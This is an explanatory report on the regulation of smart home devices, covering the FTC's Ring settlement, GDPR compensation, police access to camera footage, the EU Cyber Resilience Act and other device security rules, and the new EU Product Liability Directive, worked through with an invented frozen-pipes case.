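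The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to pay $5.8 million. According to the complaint, Ring had sold more than a million indoor cameras since 2016, so the payment came to less than $6 per camera. The FTC's bargaining position was weak because the US Supreme Court had ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision under which the FTC sued Ring does not allow courts to order refunds. Without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win a case before its own administrative judges and then go to court for the money.

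The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. After a hacker accessed cameras used by customers of Verkada, a security camera firm, the FTC reached a settlement that required Verkada to set up a security programme over its alleged security failures. The settlement's $2.95 million penalty was for unwanted marketing emails.

In 2024 the FTC sent more than $5.6 million of Ring's money to customers in 117,044 payments, averaging about $48 each. It chose recipients by the type of device they had owned and when, so they did not have to prove that anyone had watched them. A guest or nanny on the footage received nothing unless they had also owned a qualifying camera.

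The order also required Ring to send a prescribed letter to everyone who had an account before February 2018. The letter said that a few employees had viewed videos without permission and no longer worked there. It didn't mention the password attacks or the use of videos to train algorithms. Ring did not have to send it to someone who bought a camera in late 2018 and had a hacker speak to their child in 2019.

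Ring must run a privacy and security programme for twenty years, with an independent assessment every two years and an annual certification from its chief executive. It must also report certain incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised access to recordings from ten or more accounts and any access to recordings that another law already requires it to report to the government. The January 2018 incident, in which an employee watched one colleague, would probably fall below the ten-account threshold. Later orders may be shorter. The law blog Inside Privacy describes a proposed data-security order against Illuminate, an education technology company, that would end after ten years.

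### Deleting what the company learned

Deleting a video does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. If Ring had paid $5.8 million but kept its models, it would have kept some of the benefit of using the recordings. The order therefore required Ring to delete the old recordings that staff had reviewed and annotated for research, along with any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from them. Ring also had to delete faceprints collected before March 2018.

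This remedy reflects the argument from benefit, but the order limits it in two ways. It applies only to work based on recordings from before March 2018. The court approved the order more than five years later, and Ring may have replaced much of that work by then. Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible" and its chief executive explained why in a sworn statement. That statement goes to the FTC, so customers cannot directly judge the explanation.

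The FTC had used the remedy before, for example in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures. The EU's national regulators can also order a developer to delete a model if it has used personal data unlawfully, according to a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings those regulators together. In practice, both remedies depend on the company knowing which data went into which model.

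### Alexa and later US orders

On the day the FTC announced its action against Ring, Amazon also agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to delete children's Alexa recordings when parents asked. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act gives parents control over data that online services collect from children under 13, and it allows civil penalties. This is why the Alexa payment was over four times as large as Ring's, although the Alexa case included no allegation that staff had spied on people in their bedrooms. The penalty went to the US Treasury, not to the families. The order also barred Amazon from using recordings subject to deletion requests to improve its products. Amazon denied breaking the law and said it had designed its children's service to comply.

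States have brought some of the more recent cases. In January 2025 New York's attorney general secured $450,000 from three companies that distribute eufy home cameras, alleging that they had failed to secure customers' private videos. The blogger Dissent (2025) reproduced the announcement, *Attorney General James Secures $450,000 from Companies Selling Home Security Cameras*. The case shows that distributors can be held responsible for a camera's security, which matters when the manufacturer is abroad. In 2026 Florida settled with Roku, the television streaming company, which it had accused of illegally collecting and selling children's data. Law360's *Fla., Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Suit* reports that Roku will spend an estimated $25 million on parental controls and privacy protections.

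The FTC's order of August 2026 concerned "Active Listening", a service that Cox Media Group and two other firms had promoted as using AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's devices. The FTC (2026) alleged that the firms had deceived their marketing customers by falsely claiming to offer this service, and they agreed to pay $930,000 in total. Because the case was about that false claim and the recordings may never have existed, it is not evidence that smart speakers send private conversations to advertisers.

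### What the GDPR adds

The EU's data protection law gives the injured person their own claim. The law can apply to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there. DJI is very likely a controller under it, because DJI decides how its servers handle the Romo's data.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of current technology and cost. Regulators enforce it with fines. Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that the French regulator fined a government agency €5 million after a cyberattack exposed jobseekers' data. The regulator criticised lax password settings and the lack of two-factor login for exposed staff accounts. The FTC alleged similar failures at Ring.

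Article 33 requires the controller to tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Missing the deadline is a separate violation. Gibson Dunn reports that in May 2026 the Irish regulator published a decision fining a bank €250,000 for poor security and another €27,500 for late notice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only of high-risk breaches.

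Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high. It makes an exception if the controller has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to occur. DJI could argue that its February fixes did this. An owner might answer that the fixes don't protect any floor plan that a stranger had already copied. In its public account, DJI mentions no notice to regulators or individual owners, and tells owners only that they don't need to do anything.

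The lack of notice would most hurt Romo owners who want compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR lets anyone claim from a controller for financial or non-material damage, including distress. The claimant has to show a violation, actual damage and a causal link between them. Azdoufal's laptop catalogued thousands of homes, but an owner who never learns that theirs was among them has no evidence to bring to court.

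On other points, the EU's Court of Justice has helped claimants. In 2023 it ruled that they need not show that their distress reached any minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, it held that a well-founded fear that data will be misused can count as damage. The controller must prove that its security was appropriate, and it can still be liable even if a criminal carried out the attack. Payments can still be small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be suitable for simple loss of control over data scraped from Facebook.

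Gibson Dunn reports that the Court of Justice also confirmed in 2026 that a person cannot recover damages if their own conduct was the determining cause of the harm. A camera company might use this against a customer who had reused a password. The argument would be weak if the company had also let attackers try thousands of logins a second, because that failure would have helped them exploit the reused password.

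EU and UK law treat spying by staff differently. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that a controller cannot escape liability just by showing that an employee ignored instructions. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that an employer was not liable for a worker who had leaked colleagues' payroll data out of spite. An English claimant would therefore do better to base the claim on the company's own conduct. If Ring had run its 2017 system in the UK, a claimant could argue that Ring should never have let every employee open every bedroom video.

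| | US: the FTC Act | EU: the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case | Only the FTC | The regulator or the injured person |
| What the victim must prove | Nothing, but the victim has no control over the case | A violation, actual damage and a link between them |
| Money for distress | None directly; some settlements pay refunds | Yes, though often a small sum |
| Who can receive money | In the Ring case, owners of certain devices | Anyone harmed, including guests and domestic workers |
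| Notice of a breach | No general duty; state laws cover some data | Notice to the regulator, and to the people affected if the risk is high |

The FTC's route was better for a Ring customer who had no idea whether anyone had watched them, because they received $48 without needing a lawyer. The child who needed therapy would have had a much stronger claim under the GDPR, and so would a nanny whom a Ring employee had watched. Americans can also sue under state privacy or negligence law, but since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), federal courts have required a concrete injury and do not normally award damages for the risk of a future one. State breach laws tend to focus on data such as identity numbers, bank details and passwords, so a company may not have to notify anyone when a living-room video leaks.

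### When the police want the footage

Police can ask the account holder for a clip, which the account holder is free to refuse, or they can go to the company. Under the US Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company that stores customers' communications may give the contents to police if the customer consents, or if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. The company may refuse an emergency request but must comply with a valid search warrant, which police generally need to get stored video if the company won't hand it over. Ring told Senator Edward Markey in July 2022 that it had given police footage in emergencies 11 times that year without the owner's consent.

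The FTC's order does not limit these powers. Ring's staff may view recordings without the customer's consent to comply with legal process, to prevent harm or in connection with an investigation of suspected crime. The exception for investigations does not mention a warrant, so the order does far more to stop employees from viewing recordings out of curiosity than to limit police access.

EU law gives companies less freedom to volunteer data to police. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle rely on its own legitimate interest in detecting crime to justify sharing data with police. It can share data when a law obliges it to, and the GDPR also allows processing needed to protect someone's life. UK law permits companies to disclose data to help detect a crime if withholding it would be likely to prejudice that aim, but police need a legal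 order to compel disclosure.

Ring has changed how it handles police requests for footage more than once. In 2024 it closed a tool that let police ask camera owners for footage through its Neighbors app. In 2025 it introduced a replacement with Axon, a police technology company, and announced a similar partnership with Flock Safety, which runs number-plate cameras. Ring dropped the Flock plan in February 2026, before it launched. Lichtenberg links the decision to the backlash against a Super Bowl advertisement in which networked Ring cameras searched for a lost dog, while Ring said the project would take more time and resources than expected. Both the Axon tool and the Flock plan let owners decide whether to share their footage.

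That same month, Google retrieved video from a Nest doorbell for investigators looking into the abduction of Nancy Guthrie, the mother of a US television presenter. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* notes that the footage had earlier seemed to be gone. Few people would object to its recovery in that case, but a company that can recover a clip can also be made to do so in less serious investigations. And owners who believe a clip no longer exists cannot make an informed choice about what to record.

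The default encryption that Ring began to introduce in September 2026 could matter more than any of the company's partnerships. If it works as Ring describes, police who serve a warrant after Ring has deleted its copy of the keys will not get watchable video from the company and will have to turn to the account holder.

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one member state to directly order many online service providers in another to produce data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. For content such as video, a judge or court must issue or approve the order, and the suspected offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, which probably includes cloud storage of doorbell recordings.

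A company that obeys a warrant in good faith has a complete defence under the Stored Communications Act. If a company knowingly hands over footage that the Act protects, the customer can sue. The Act sets minimum damages of $1,000, about twenty times the average Ring refund, but some courts first require proof of actual loss.

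## What must manufacturers do before a device is sold and while it is supported?

Fines, refunds and lawsuits over leaked recordings come after the leak, but lawmakers have also begun to set duties that apply before a device reaches a home. The most demanding are in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents under the Act since 11 September 2026, but most of it, including their duties on design, updates and support, does not apply until 11 December 2027.

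### Which products and servers the Act covers

The Act applies to almost any hardware or software on the EU market that can connect to another device or a network. It also covers "remote data processing", meaning software that runs elsewhere but is needed for one of the product's functions, if the manufacturer designed it or took responsibility for it. One example in the Act's introductory text is a smart-home manufacturer's cloud service for controlling devices remotely. For a video doorbell, the Act would therefore cover the servers that store clips and deliver the live view to the app.

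The Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. If a camera maker sends video to an AI model that Amazon trained and hosts, as Kami Vision does, the Act covers the camera maker's own software but probably not Amazon's model. A separate EU law, NIS2, sets security duties for larger cloud companies. The Act also doesn't govern the security of a manufacturer's internal systems as a whole, so it is unclear how far it would restrict employees' access to customers' videos. Failure to restrict that access was the main failing the FTC alleged at Ring.

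Devices that enter the EU market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the design and support duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. EU product law applies to each unit separately, so if a manufacturer is still shipping a 2025 camera model in 2028, those later units will have to comply. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. An ordinary security fix would not normally count, but an update that added face recognition to an old doorbell might.

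### Secure by default

Before selling a device, the manufacturer must assess its security risks and document how it has dealt with them. The Act lists 13 properties that a product should have where they are applicable, and a manufacturer that leaves one out must justify the decision in its technical file. Several of them matter particularly in a home:

- The device has no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market.
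- Its original settings are secure, and the user can return to them.
- Where applicable, security updates install automatically unless the user opts out.
- It blocks unauthorised access and reports possible intrusions.
- It collects only the data that its intended purpose requires.
- It records access to data and functions, although the user can turn this off.
- The user can permanently delete all data and settings.

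The list doesn't mention passwords. A camera with the same password as every other unit would clearly fail the requirement for secure settings, but the manufacturer can choose how to meet that requirement. This leaves room for better methods than passwords, but it also makes compliance harder for a buyer to judge.

Manufacturers can weaken the limit on data collection because they define a device's intended purpose in their instructions and advertising. The limit could stop an air fryer from collecting its owner's location, which it has little need for. But it is unlikely to stop a doorbell from collecting faceprints if the manufacturer sells it as a way to recognise visitors, because the doorbell needs them for that purpose.

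The access record could help an account holder who suspects that a former partner is still watching. It would not necessarily trigger a warning, because the former partner's login is still authorised. The courier from the earlier example gets no right to see the record. The Act also does not deal with a doorbell that matches the courier to the wrong name, because a mistake is a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it.

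### Fixing flaws, and for how long

Manufacturers must also look for flaws after the sale. The European Union requires them to keep a list of the software components in each product, test its security regularly, give people an address for reporting flaws, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Security updates must be free. If a flaw is in a component, the manufacturer must tell whoever maintains that component and share any fix it has developed.

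Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from changes to a device's features where technically feasible. This should reduce how often owners have to accept unwanted changes to get a security fix.

The Act mostly exempts volunteers who publish free code. A lock manufacturer that uses their code must check it and deal with its vulnerabilities. Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines.

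These duties last for the support period, which must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. It must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. If people normally use a smart lock for 12 years, the manufacturer should plan to support it for about that long rather than stop at five.

When setting the support period, a manufacturer must consider what users reasonably expect and may also consider how long competitors support similar products. These factors could conflict. Kustosch and colleagues found that users tend to expect longer support than they get, but if every lock maker offers five years, each can cite the others to justify its own period. The European Commission can set a longer minimum for a type of product if market data suggest that support periods are inadequate. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely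 Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes non-binding guidance from July 2026, with 67 practical examples, on support periods, remote data processing and substantial modification.

Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. That date matters more than the number of years, because the support period under the Act appears to start when a unit enters the EU market. If a doorbell with five years of support reaches a wholesaler in January 2028 and a household buys it a year later, the household gets four years of fixes, ending in January 2033. If the doorbell works until 2038, nobody has to repair new flaws in it for the last five years. The manufacturer must keep each old security update available for at least ten years, which helps someone who resets the doorbell but doesn't fix flaws discovered after support ends.

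### Stricter checks for locks, cameras and assistants

Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. The Act restricts self-assessment for products it classes as "important", which include smart locks, security cameras, baby monitors, alarm systems, general-purpose home assistants and connected toys that speak or film.

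Manufacturers may still assess these products themselves if they fully apply a recognised technical standard or hold a suitable EU security certificate. Otherwise, an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine the design and samples of the product or audit the company's quality system.

Much therefore depends on standards that are still being prepared. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported that the standards organisation ETSI had begun an approval process for 17 of them in August. The first standard to support the Act, which sets general principles for all kinds of products, appeared on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 standards are in preparation (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). If the standard for locks isn't ready in time, lock makers will all need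 notified bodies at once. Under the Act, member states must try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026.

Whether a product faces the stricter checks depends on its core function. A robot vacuum's core function is cleaning, so one with a camera and a microphone would probably stay in the ordinary category, even though it can film more of a home than a fixed security camera. CAICT's *Commission adopts Regulation 2025/2392 amending the Cyber Resilience Act* summarises an EU regulation of December 2025 that gives technical descriptions of the important categories.

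Independent assessment gives the public little information. The notified body may release its evaluation report only if the manufacturer agrees, and the manufacturer doesn't have to publish its list of software components. A household would see the CE mark and the declaration but not the test results.

### Importers, shops and penalties

An importer must confirm that the manufacturer has carried out the right assessment and prepared the technical file. A retailer has a lighter duty, mainly to check for the CE mark, contact details, instructions and the end date of support. Neither may supply a product it has reason to believe is insecure, and both must tell the manufacturer about any vulnerability they learn of. If the product presents a significant security risk, they must also tell the market surveillance authority, the public body that can order a recall.

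A shop that sells a camera under its own brand, or an importer that substantially modifies one, takes on all the manufacturer's duties. This prevents a store from putting its name on another company's camera and then disclaiming responsibility for updates.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the manufacturer's main duties. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for importers and retailers, and €5 million or 1% for giving misleading information to an authority or a notified body. Consumer organisations will also be able to bring collective actions, but the Act does not itself give an injured household a right to compensation.

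The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties have not been delayed, despite several changes around the Act since 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) contains a formal correction affecting every language version. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records that the AI Act's security requirement has been aligned with the Cyber Resilience Act since 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that other parts of the EU's plan to simplify its digital laws were still under negotiation that month. The European Commission's July guidance confirmed that the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties would apply from 11 December 2027.

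### Shorter rules elsewhere

The UK acted earlier and requires less. Its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime, in force since 29 April 2024, turned the first three of the 13 guidelines in the government's 2018 code into law. Each device needs a unique password or one that the user sets. The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when people who report them can expect a reply. It must also state how long it will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum, so a manufacturer could comply by clearly stating that it will update a smart lock for one year.

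Australia followed a similar model. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Security Standards for Smart Devices) Rules 2025* (2025) cover passwords, reports of security issues and support periods. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Rules 2025 for Smart Devices were adopted* notes that passwords must not follow predictable or public patterns, and that the rules exclude phones, tablets and computers. A statement of compliance must accompany each device, and both the manufacturer and the supplier must keep a copy for at least five years. According to MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*, the rules apply to devices made on or after 4 March 2026, so shops can still sell older stock.

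Since 1 August 2025, the EU's law on radio equipment has required wireless devices that connect to the internet to avoid harming networks, and many must also protect personal data or guard against payment fraud. The European Commission (2026) has repealed these design rules with effect from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes over.

In the US, California and Oregon have required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since January 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, a unique password counts as reasonable, and so does making the user create a new login before first use. Neither state requires a support period.

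| Rules | Who must comply | Main requirements | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, mainly from December 2027 | Manufacturers, importers and retailers | Secure design, prompt fixes and usually at least five years of support | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover; recall |
| EU radio equipment rules, August 2025 to December 2027 | Manufacturers, importers and retailers | Protection of networks and, for many devices, personal data and payments | Penalties under national law; recall |
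| UK product security regime, since April 2024 | Manufacturers, importers and retailers | No shared passwords, a contact for reports and a stated support period | Up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue; recall |
| Australian standards, since March 2026 | Manufacturers and suppliers | Similar to the UK | Orders to comply, stop supply or recall; public naming |
| California and Oregon laws, since January 2020 | Manufacturers | Reasonable security features | Action by public officials; no private lawsuits under these laws |

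### The US Cyber Trust Mark

A label can instead help buyers choose secure products without forcing manufacturers to make them. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, created a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices called the Cyber Trust Mark. A manufacturer would have an approved laboratory test its product and then apply to one of several private organizations that administer the label. Products that passed could carry a shield logo and a code that shoppers scan to find out how long the manufacturer promises updates and how to set up the device securely. The scheme also covers the app and cloud service the device needs.

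The FCC conditionally approved 11 label administrators and chose UL Solutions, a large US testing company, to lead them. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the agency paused the programme in June 2025 over UL's testing sites in China and its joint venture with a Chinese firm. Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) describes an investigation by the FCC's internal national security group that also covered other administrators. One of them, CTIA Certification, left in August 2025. UL resigned as lead administrator on 19 December, saying it had delivered many of the role's "foundational elements".

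The FCC (2026) then invited applications from new label administrators between 27 January and 24 February. In April it chose the US non-profit ioXt Alliance as the programme's new leader. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), staff were still reviewing UL's recommendations and would later ask the public to comment on them. The government provides no money for the programme, so the administrators must share its costs.

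In April 2026 the label had an official leader but no final rules for testing products, and it appears not to have reached shops by late 2026. A presidential order from June 2025 calls for consumer smart devices supplied to the federal government to carry the label by 4 January 2027, which now looks very hard to meet. The delay also matters in California, where a 2022 amendment allows a device with a label that meets federal criteria to satisfy the state's security law.

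### Do manufacturers comply, and do buyers care?

There is more evidence on what manufacturers disclose than on how secure their products are. In November 2024, FTC staff published a review of the web pages for 184 connected products. Nearly 89% of the pages didn't state how long the product would receive software updates. No general US law required manufacturers to publish this information, so the figure reflects voluntary disclosure.

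In 2018, fewer than one in ten manufacturers of connected consumer products gave researchers a public way to report flaws, according to the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. The share rose to about a third in 2024, the year the UK made such a contact compulsory. The count includes companies from around the world, some of which may not sell in Britain, so it does not directly measure compliance with UK law. Still, most of the companies had no public contact in 2024, although providing one is among the cheapest duties to meet on any of these lists.

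In a British study from 2020, Shane Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose between devices that differed in price, features and security labels. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, but they were least likely to choose one whose label suggested poor security. The maker of a poorly secured device would therefore do better to leave off a voluntary label, which is a good reason to make labels compulsory if they are meant to warn buyers.

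Those choices were hypothetical, but Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 participants a financial reason to answer honestly. Participants were willing to pay significantly more for better privacy and security, but they placed the least value on multi-factor login, largely because they found it inconvenient. Few Ring customers turned it on in 2019 either, although it would have stopped many of the attacks on their accounts. Buyers' preferences can improve the market as a whole even when buyers undervalue the most important protections.

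### When support ends or the manufacturer closes

In April 2022 the US company Insteon switched off the servers behind its smart-home hubs without warning. Customers lost remote control of their lights and other devices until a group of them bought the business and restarted the service. The robot vacuum maker Neato closed in 2023. Its parent company promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years but ended it in 2025, so owners had to start their vacuums by hand.

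Longer support can also end badly, though the effects were milder for owners of Google's first Nest thermostats. In October 2025, Google ended support for models from 2011 and 2012. Owners could no longer use the app but could still turn the dial, so they didn't lose their heating.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is about to close must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. An importer that learns of the closure must do the same. Under these rules, Insteon's customers would at least have had notice. But the Act does not require anyone to take over the updates, set money aside for them or publish the software so that others can maintain it, and fines do little to deter a company that has run out of money.

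The support period covers security vulnerabilities but does not require the manufacturer to keep every cloud feature running, so a device could have no known vulnerabilities and still be useless. EU sales law offers some help because it makes the retailer responsible for ensuring that buyers get the updates they can reasonably expect. The customer may then have a claim against the retailer, even though the retailer never controlled the server.

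A requirement that basic functions work without the internet would help more when a manufacturer closes, because it wouldn't depend on the failed company. It wouldn't address old devices that stay online. Only the manufacturer can usually fix a new flaw in such a device, but its duty to do so ends with the support period. The remaining loss falls on the owner, who can at least unplug the device, and on strangers whose websites it may be used to attack.

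### Would these rules have caught the DJI fault?

The three UK requirements (a unique password, a published contact and a clear support date) would not have stopped DJI's server from accepting one Romo owner's token for robots in thousands of other homes. The contact would only have made the fault easier to report. Australia's standards have the same gap, and California's and Oregon's laws focus on the device, while this fault was on a server.

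When DJI launched the Romo in Europe in October 2025, the EU's radio equipment rules already required safeguards for personal data, but the fault remained until February 2026. Those rules mainly concern the equipment that a customer buys. A manufacturer can secure the robot's own connections and still overlook what its server sends to other customers.

The Cyber Resilience Act would cover the server, because the Romo needs it for remote control. Letting one customer read another's floor plan would very probably breach the requirement to prevent unauthorised access. That would give an authority grounds for a fine, which the other rules may not, but the fault might still have been missed before the sale. A robot vacuum probably falls into the ordinary category, so DJI could have assessed it without an outside examiner. The ban on selling products with known vulnerabilities does not help if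 the manufacturer has never looked for any.

An engineer can easily test whether one customer can access another's data by creating two customer accounts, linking a robot to each and trying to open the second robot's data with the first account's token. Regular security testing under the Act ought to include this test, and the technical standards could explicitly require it for any device that sends images, sound or maps to a server. The Commission could also use its power to add product categories to the Act's list, so that vacuums with cameras are treated as strictly as security cameras.

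## Who pays when a device injures someone or damages property?

Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act go to public authorities, so a household with a flooded kitchen has to recover its losses under another law. In the EU, that law changes on 9 December 2026, when *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. At that time, manufacturers had little influence over a product once it had left the factory. Both laws impose strict liability.

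An invented case shows how the new rules work. In February 2027, a Dutch company imports a smart heating control made by a US company, and a family in Munich buys it from a local shop that spring. In January 2028, while the family is away, the manufacturer sends out an update with a fault that came from its software supplier. The heating goes off, the pipes freeze and burst, and the water does €18,000 of damage. It also reaches a hard drive, and a specialist charges €600 to recover the family's photos. One parent sleeps badly for weeks but never sees a doctor.

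### When the new rules apply, and where

The Directive covers products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, until the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, the date applies to each unit separately, so a heating control that was in stock in summer 2026 stays under the 1985 rules even if it is sold in January 2027. A substantial modification can bring an older device under the new rules.

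Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts and seven had taken early steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament has since passed a law, in October, that applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Sweden will probably be late, since Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives a proposed start date of 1 January 2027.

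Owners can lose out if their country is late in writing the Directive into national law, because people cannot normally rely on an EU directive directly against a private company. Until it does, they depend on judges reading existing national law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the Directive, or on a separate claim against the state.

### Software is now a product

Under the 1985 law, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Under Article 4 of the new Directive, software counts as a product whether it sits on the device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, so nobody can use the Directive to sue over bad advice in an e-book.

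A digital service also counts as part of the device if the device needs it to perform one of its functions. The European Parliament and Council give as examples a voice assistant that controls other products and a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature. Internet access does not count, but a heating control that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may itself be defective.

The manufacturer is liable for such services, and for other components, only if they are within its control, meaning that it supplies them itself or agrees to someone else supplying them. Making a device compatible with other brands is not enough. If the Munich family had linked the heating control to another company's smart-home platform, and the platform had switched off the heating by mistake, their main claim would be against that company. They might still have a claim against the maker of the heating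 control, because a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other connected products. A control that turns the heating off on command in a hard frost may be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

The Directive exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If a manufacturer builds such code into its product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer who wrote the code, is liable for its defects.

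### Which losses count

Article 6 allows compensation for death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The family's €18,000 claim qualifies in full, whereas the 1985 law excluded the first €500 of property damage. The heating control itself does not qualify, so the family would have to ask the shop for a refund under sales law. If the boiler's manufacturer had built the faulty control into the boiler, damage to the boiler would be excluded too.

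The €600 for the photos also qualifies, but only because the family had no backup. If they could have downloaded the photos again for free, there would be no loss to compensate. The rules cover a computer used for both work and leisure, but not data used even occasionally for work, so the family could not recover the cost of restoring invoices from the same drive.

The parent probably won't be compensated for distress. The Directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised and certified and affects the person's general health. It also lets each country decide whether to compensate for suffering that follows from other covered damage, such as the distress of being driven out of a flooded home. German law generally does not compensate for such suffering when only property was damaged.

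People cannot claim under the Directive for privacy infringements, discrimination or purely financial losses alone. It covers the destruction of data, but not a leak alone. The Romo owners whose floor plans reached a stranger's laptop could not have used it, and neither could a courier whom a doorbell misidentified. They would need other laws, such as the GDPR, which gives a right to compensation.

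The words "by themselves" matter, though, because an intrusion on privacy can lead to a personal injury. If an intruder's use of a camera left a child needing therapy, as in the Ring case, and a doctor certified the harm, the child could claim for that injury under the new rules.

### What makes a device defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the public at large is *entitled* to expect or that the law requires. The test does not depend on what the particular buyer expects or what customers have become used to.

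Courts must look at all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and any ability of the product to keep learning after its sale. Foreseeable use includes ordinary inattention and the way children behave. Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a note in the manual that the heating may occasionally stop would not protect the manufacturer. In the Directive's introductory text, the European Parliament and Council state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The introductory text guides judges but does not bind them as the articles do.

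None of this sets an acceptable error rate for AI systems. A heating control that shuts down in a freeze is an easy case, but a smoke-detecting camera that misses one fire in 500 is harder. Under the Directive, judges must consider whether a safety product failed in its purpose, which favours the owner. But ordinary smoke alarms sometimes fail too, and the public may not be entitled to expect more from the camera. Courts will probably need evidence of how the model's error rate compares with that of the alternatives, and the manufacturer is likely to hold most of it.

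### Whom the family can sue

Article 8 lists the companies an injured person can claim against. The manufacturer comes first, together with the maker of any defective component that made the whole product defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable, as is the manufacturer's authorised representative, if it has appointed one. A warehouse and shipping company is liable only if there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, and shops come last on the list.

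| Company | What it owes the family | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | €18,600 | It made the control and released the update |
| Software supplier | €18,600 | Its component was defective, unless the fault came from the manufacturer's design or instructions |
| Dutch importer | €18,600 | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Warehouse company | Nothing | There is an importer in the EU |
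| Shop | Nothing | The family can identify the importer |

Liability is joint and several under Article 12, so the family can collect the full €18,600 from any one of the liable companies, but only once. The importer is probably the easiest to reach. It can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and the manufacturer from the supplier.

A very small software supplier can protect itself by agreeing with the manufacturer in advance that the manufacturer will not pass such costs back to it. The agreement has no effect on the family. Germany's draft law left out a provision for these agreements because the government thought ordinary contract law already allowed them, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

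If nobody could identify a liable company in the EU, the family could ask the shop to name one or to name its own supplier. The shop would be liable if it did not do so within one month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if an average customer would think that the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. A marketplace that clearly presents a sale as someone else's can avoid liability, even if the seller is untraceable. Denmark plans to go further for shops, with a draft law that would make a distributor pay unless it could show that it was not at fault.

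Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive. If a housing company had owned the family's flat, it would have had to claim for the damage to the walls and floors under contract or negligence law.

### What the family has to prove

The family must prove that the heating control was defective, that they suffered the damage and that the defect caused it. A plumber's report and some invoices establish the damage. To prove the other two points, they might have little more than the app's history, which shows that an update arrived on Tuesday and the heating stopped that night.

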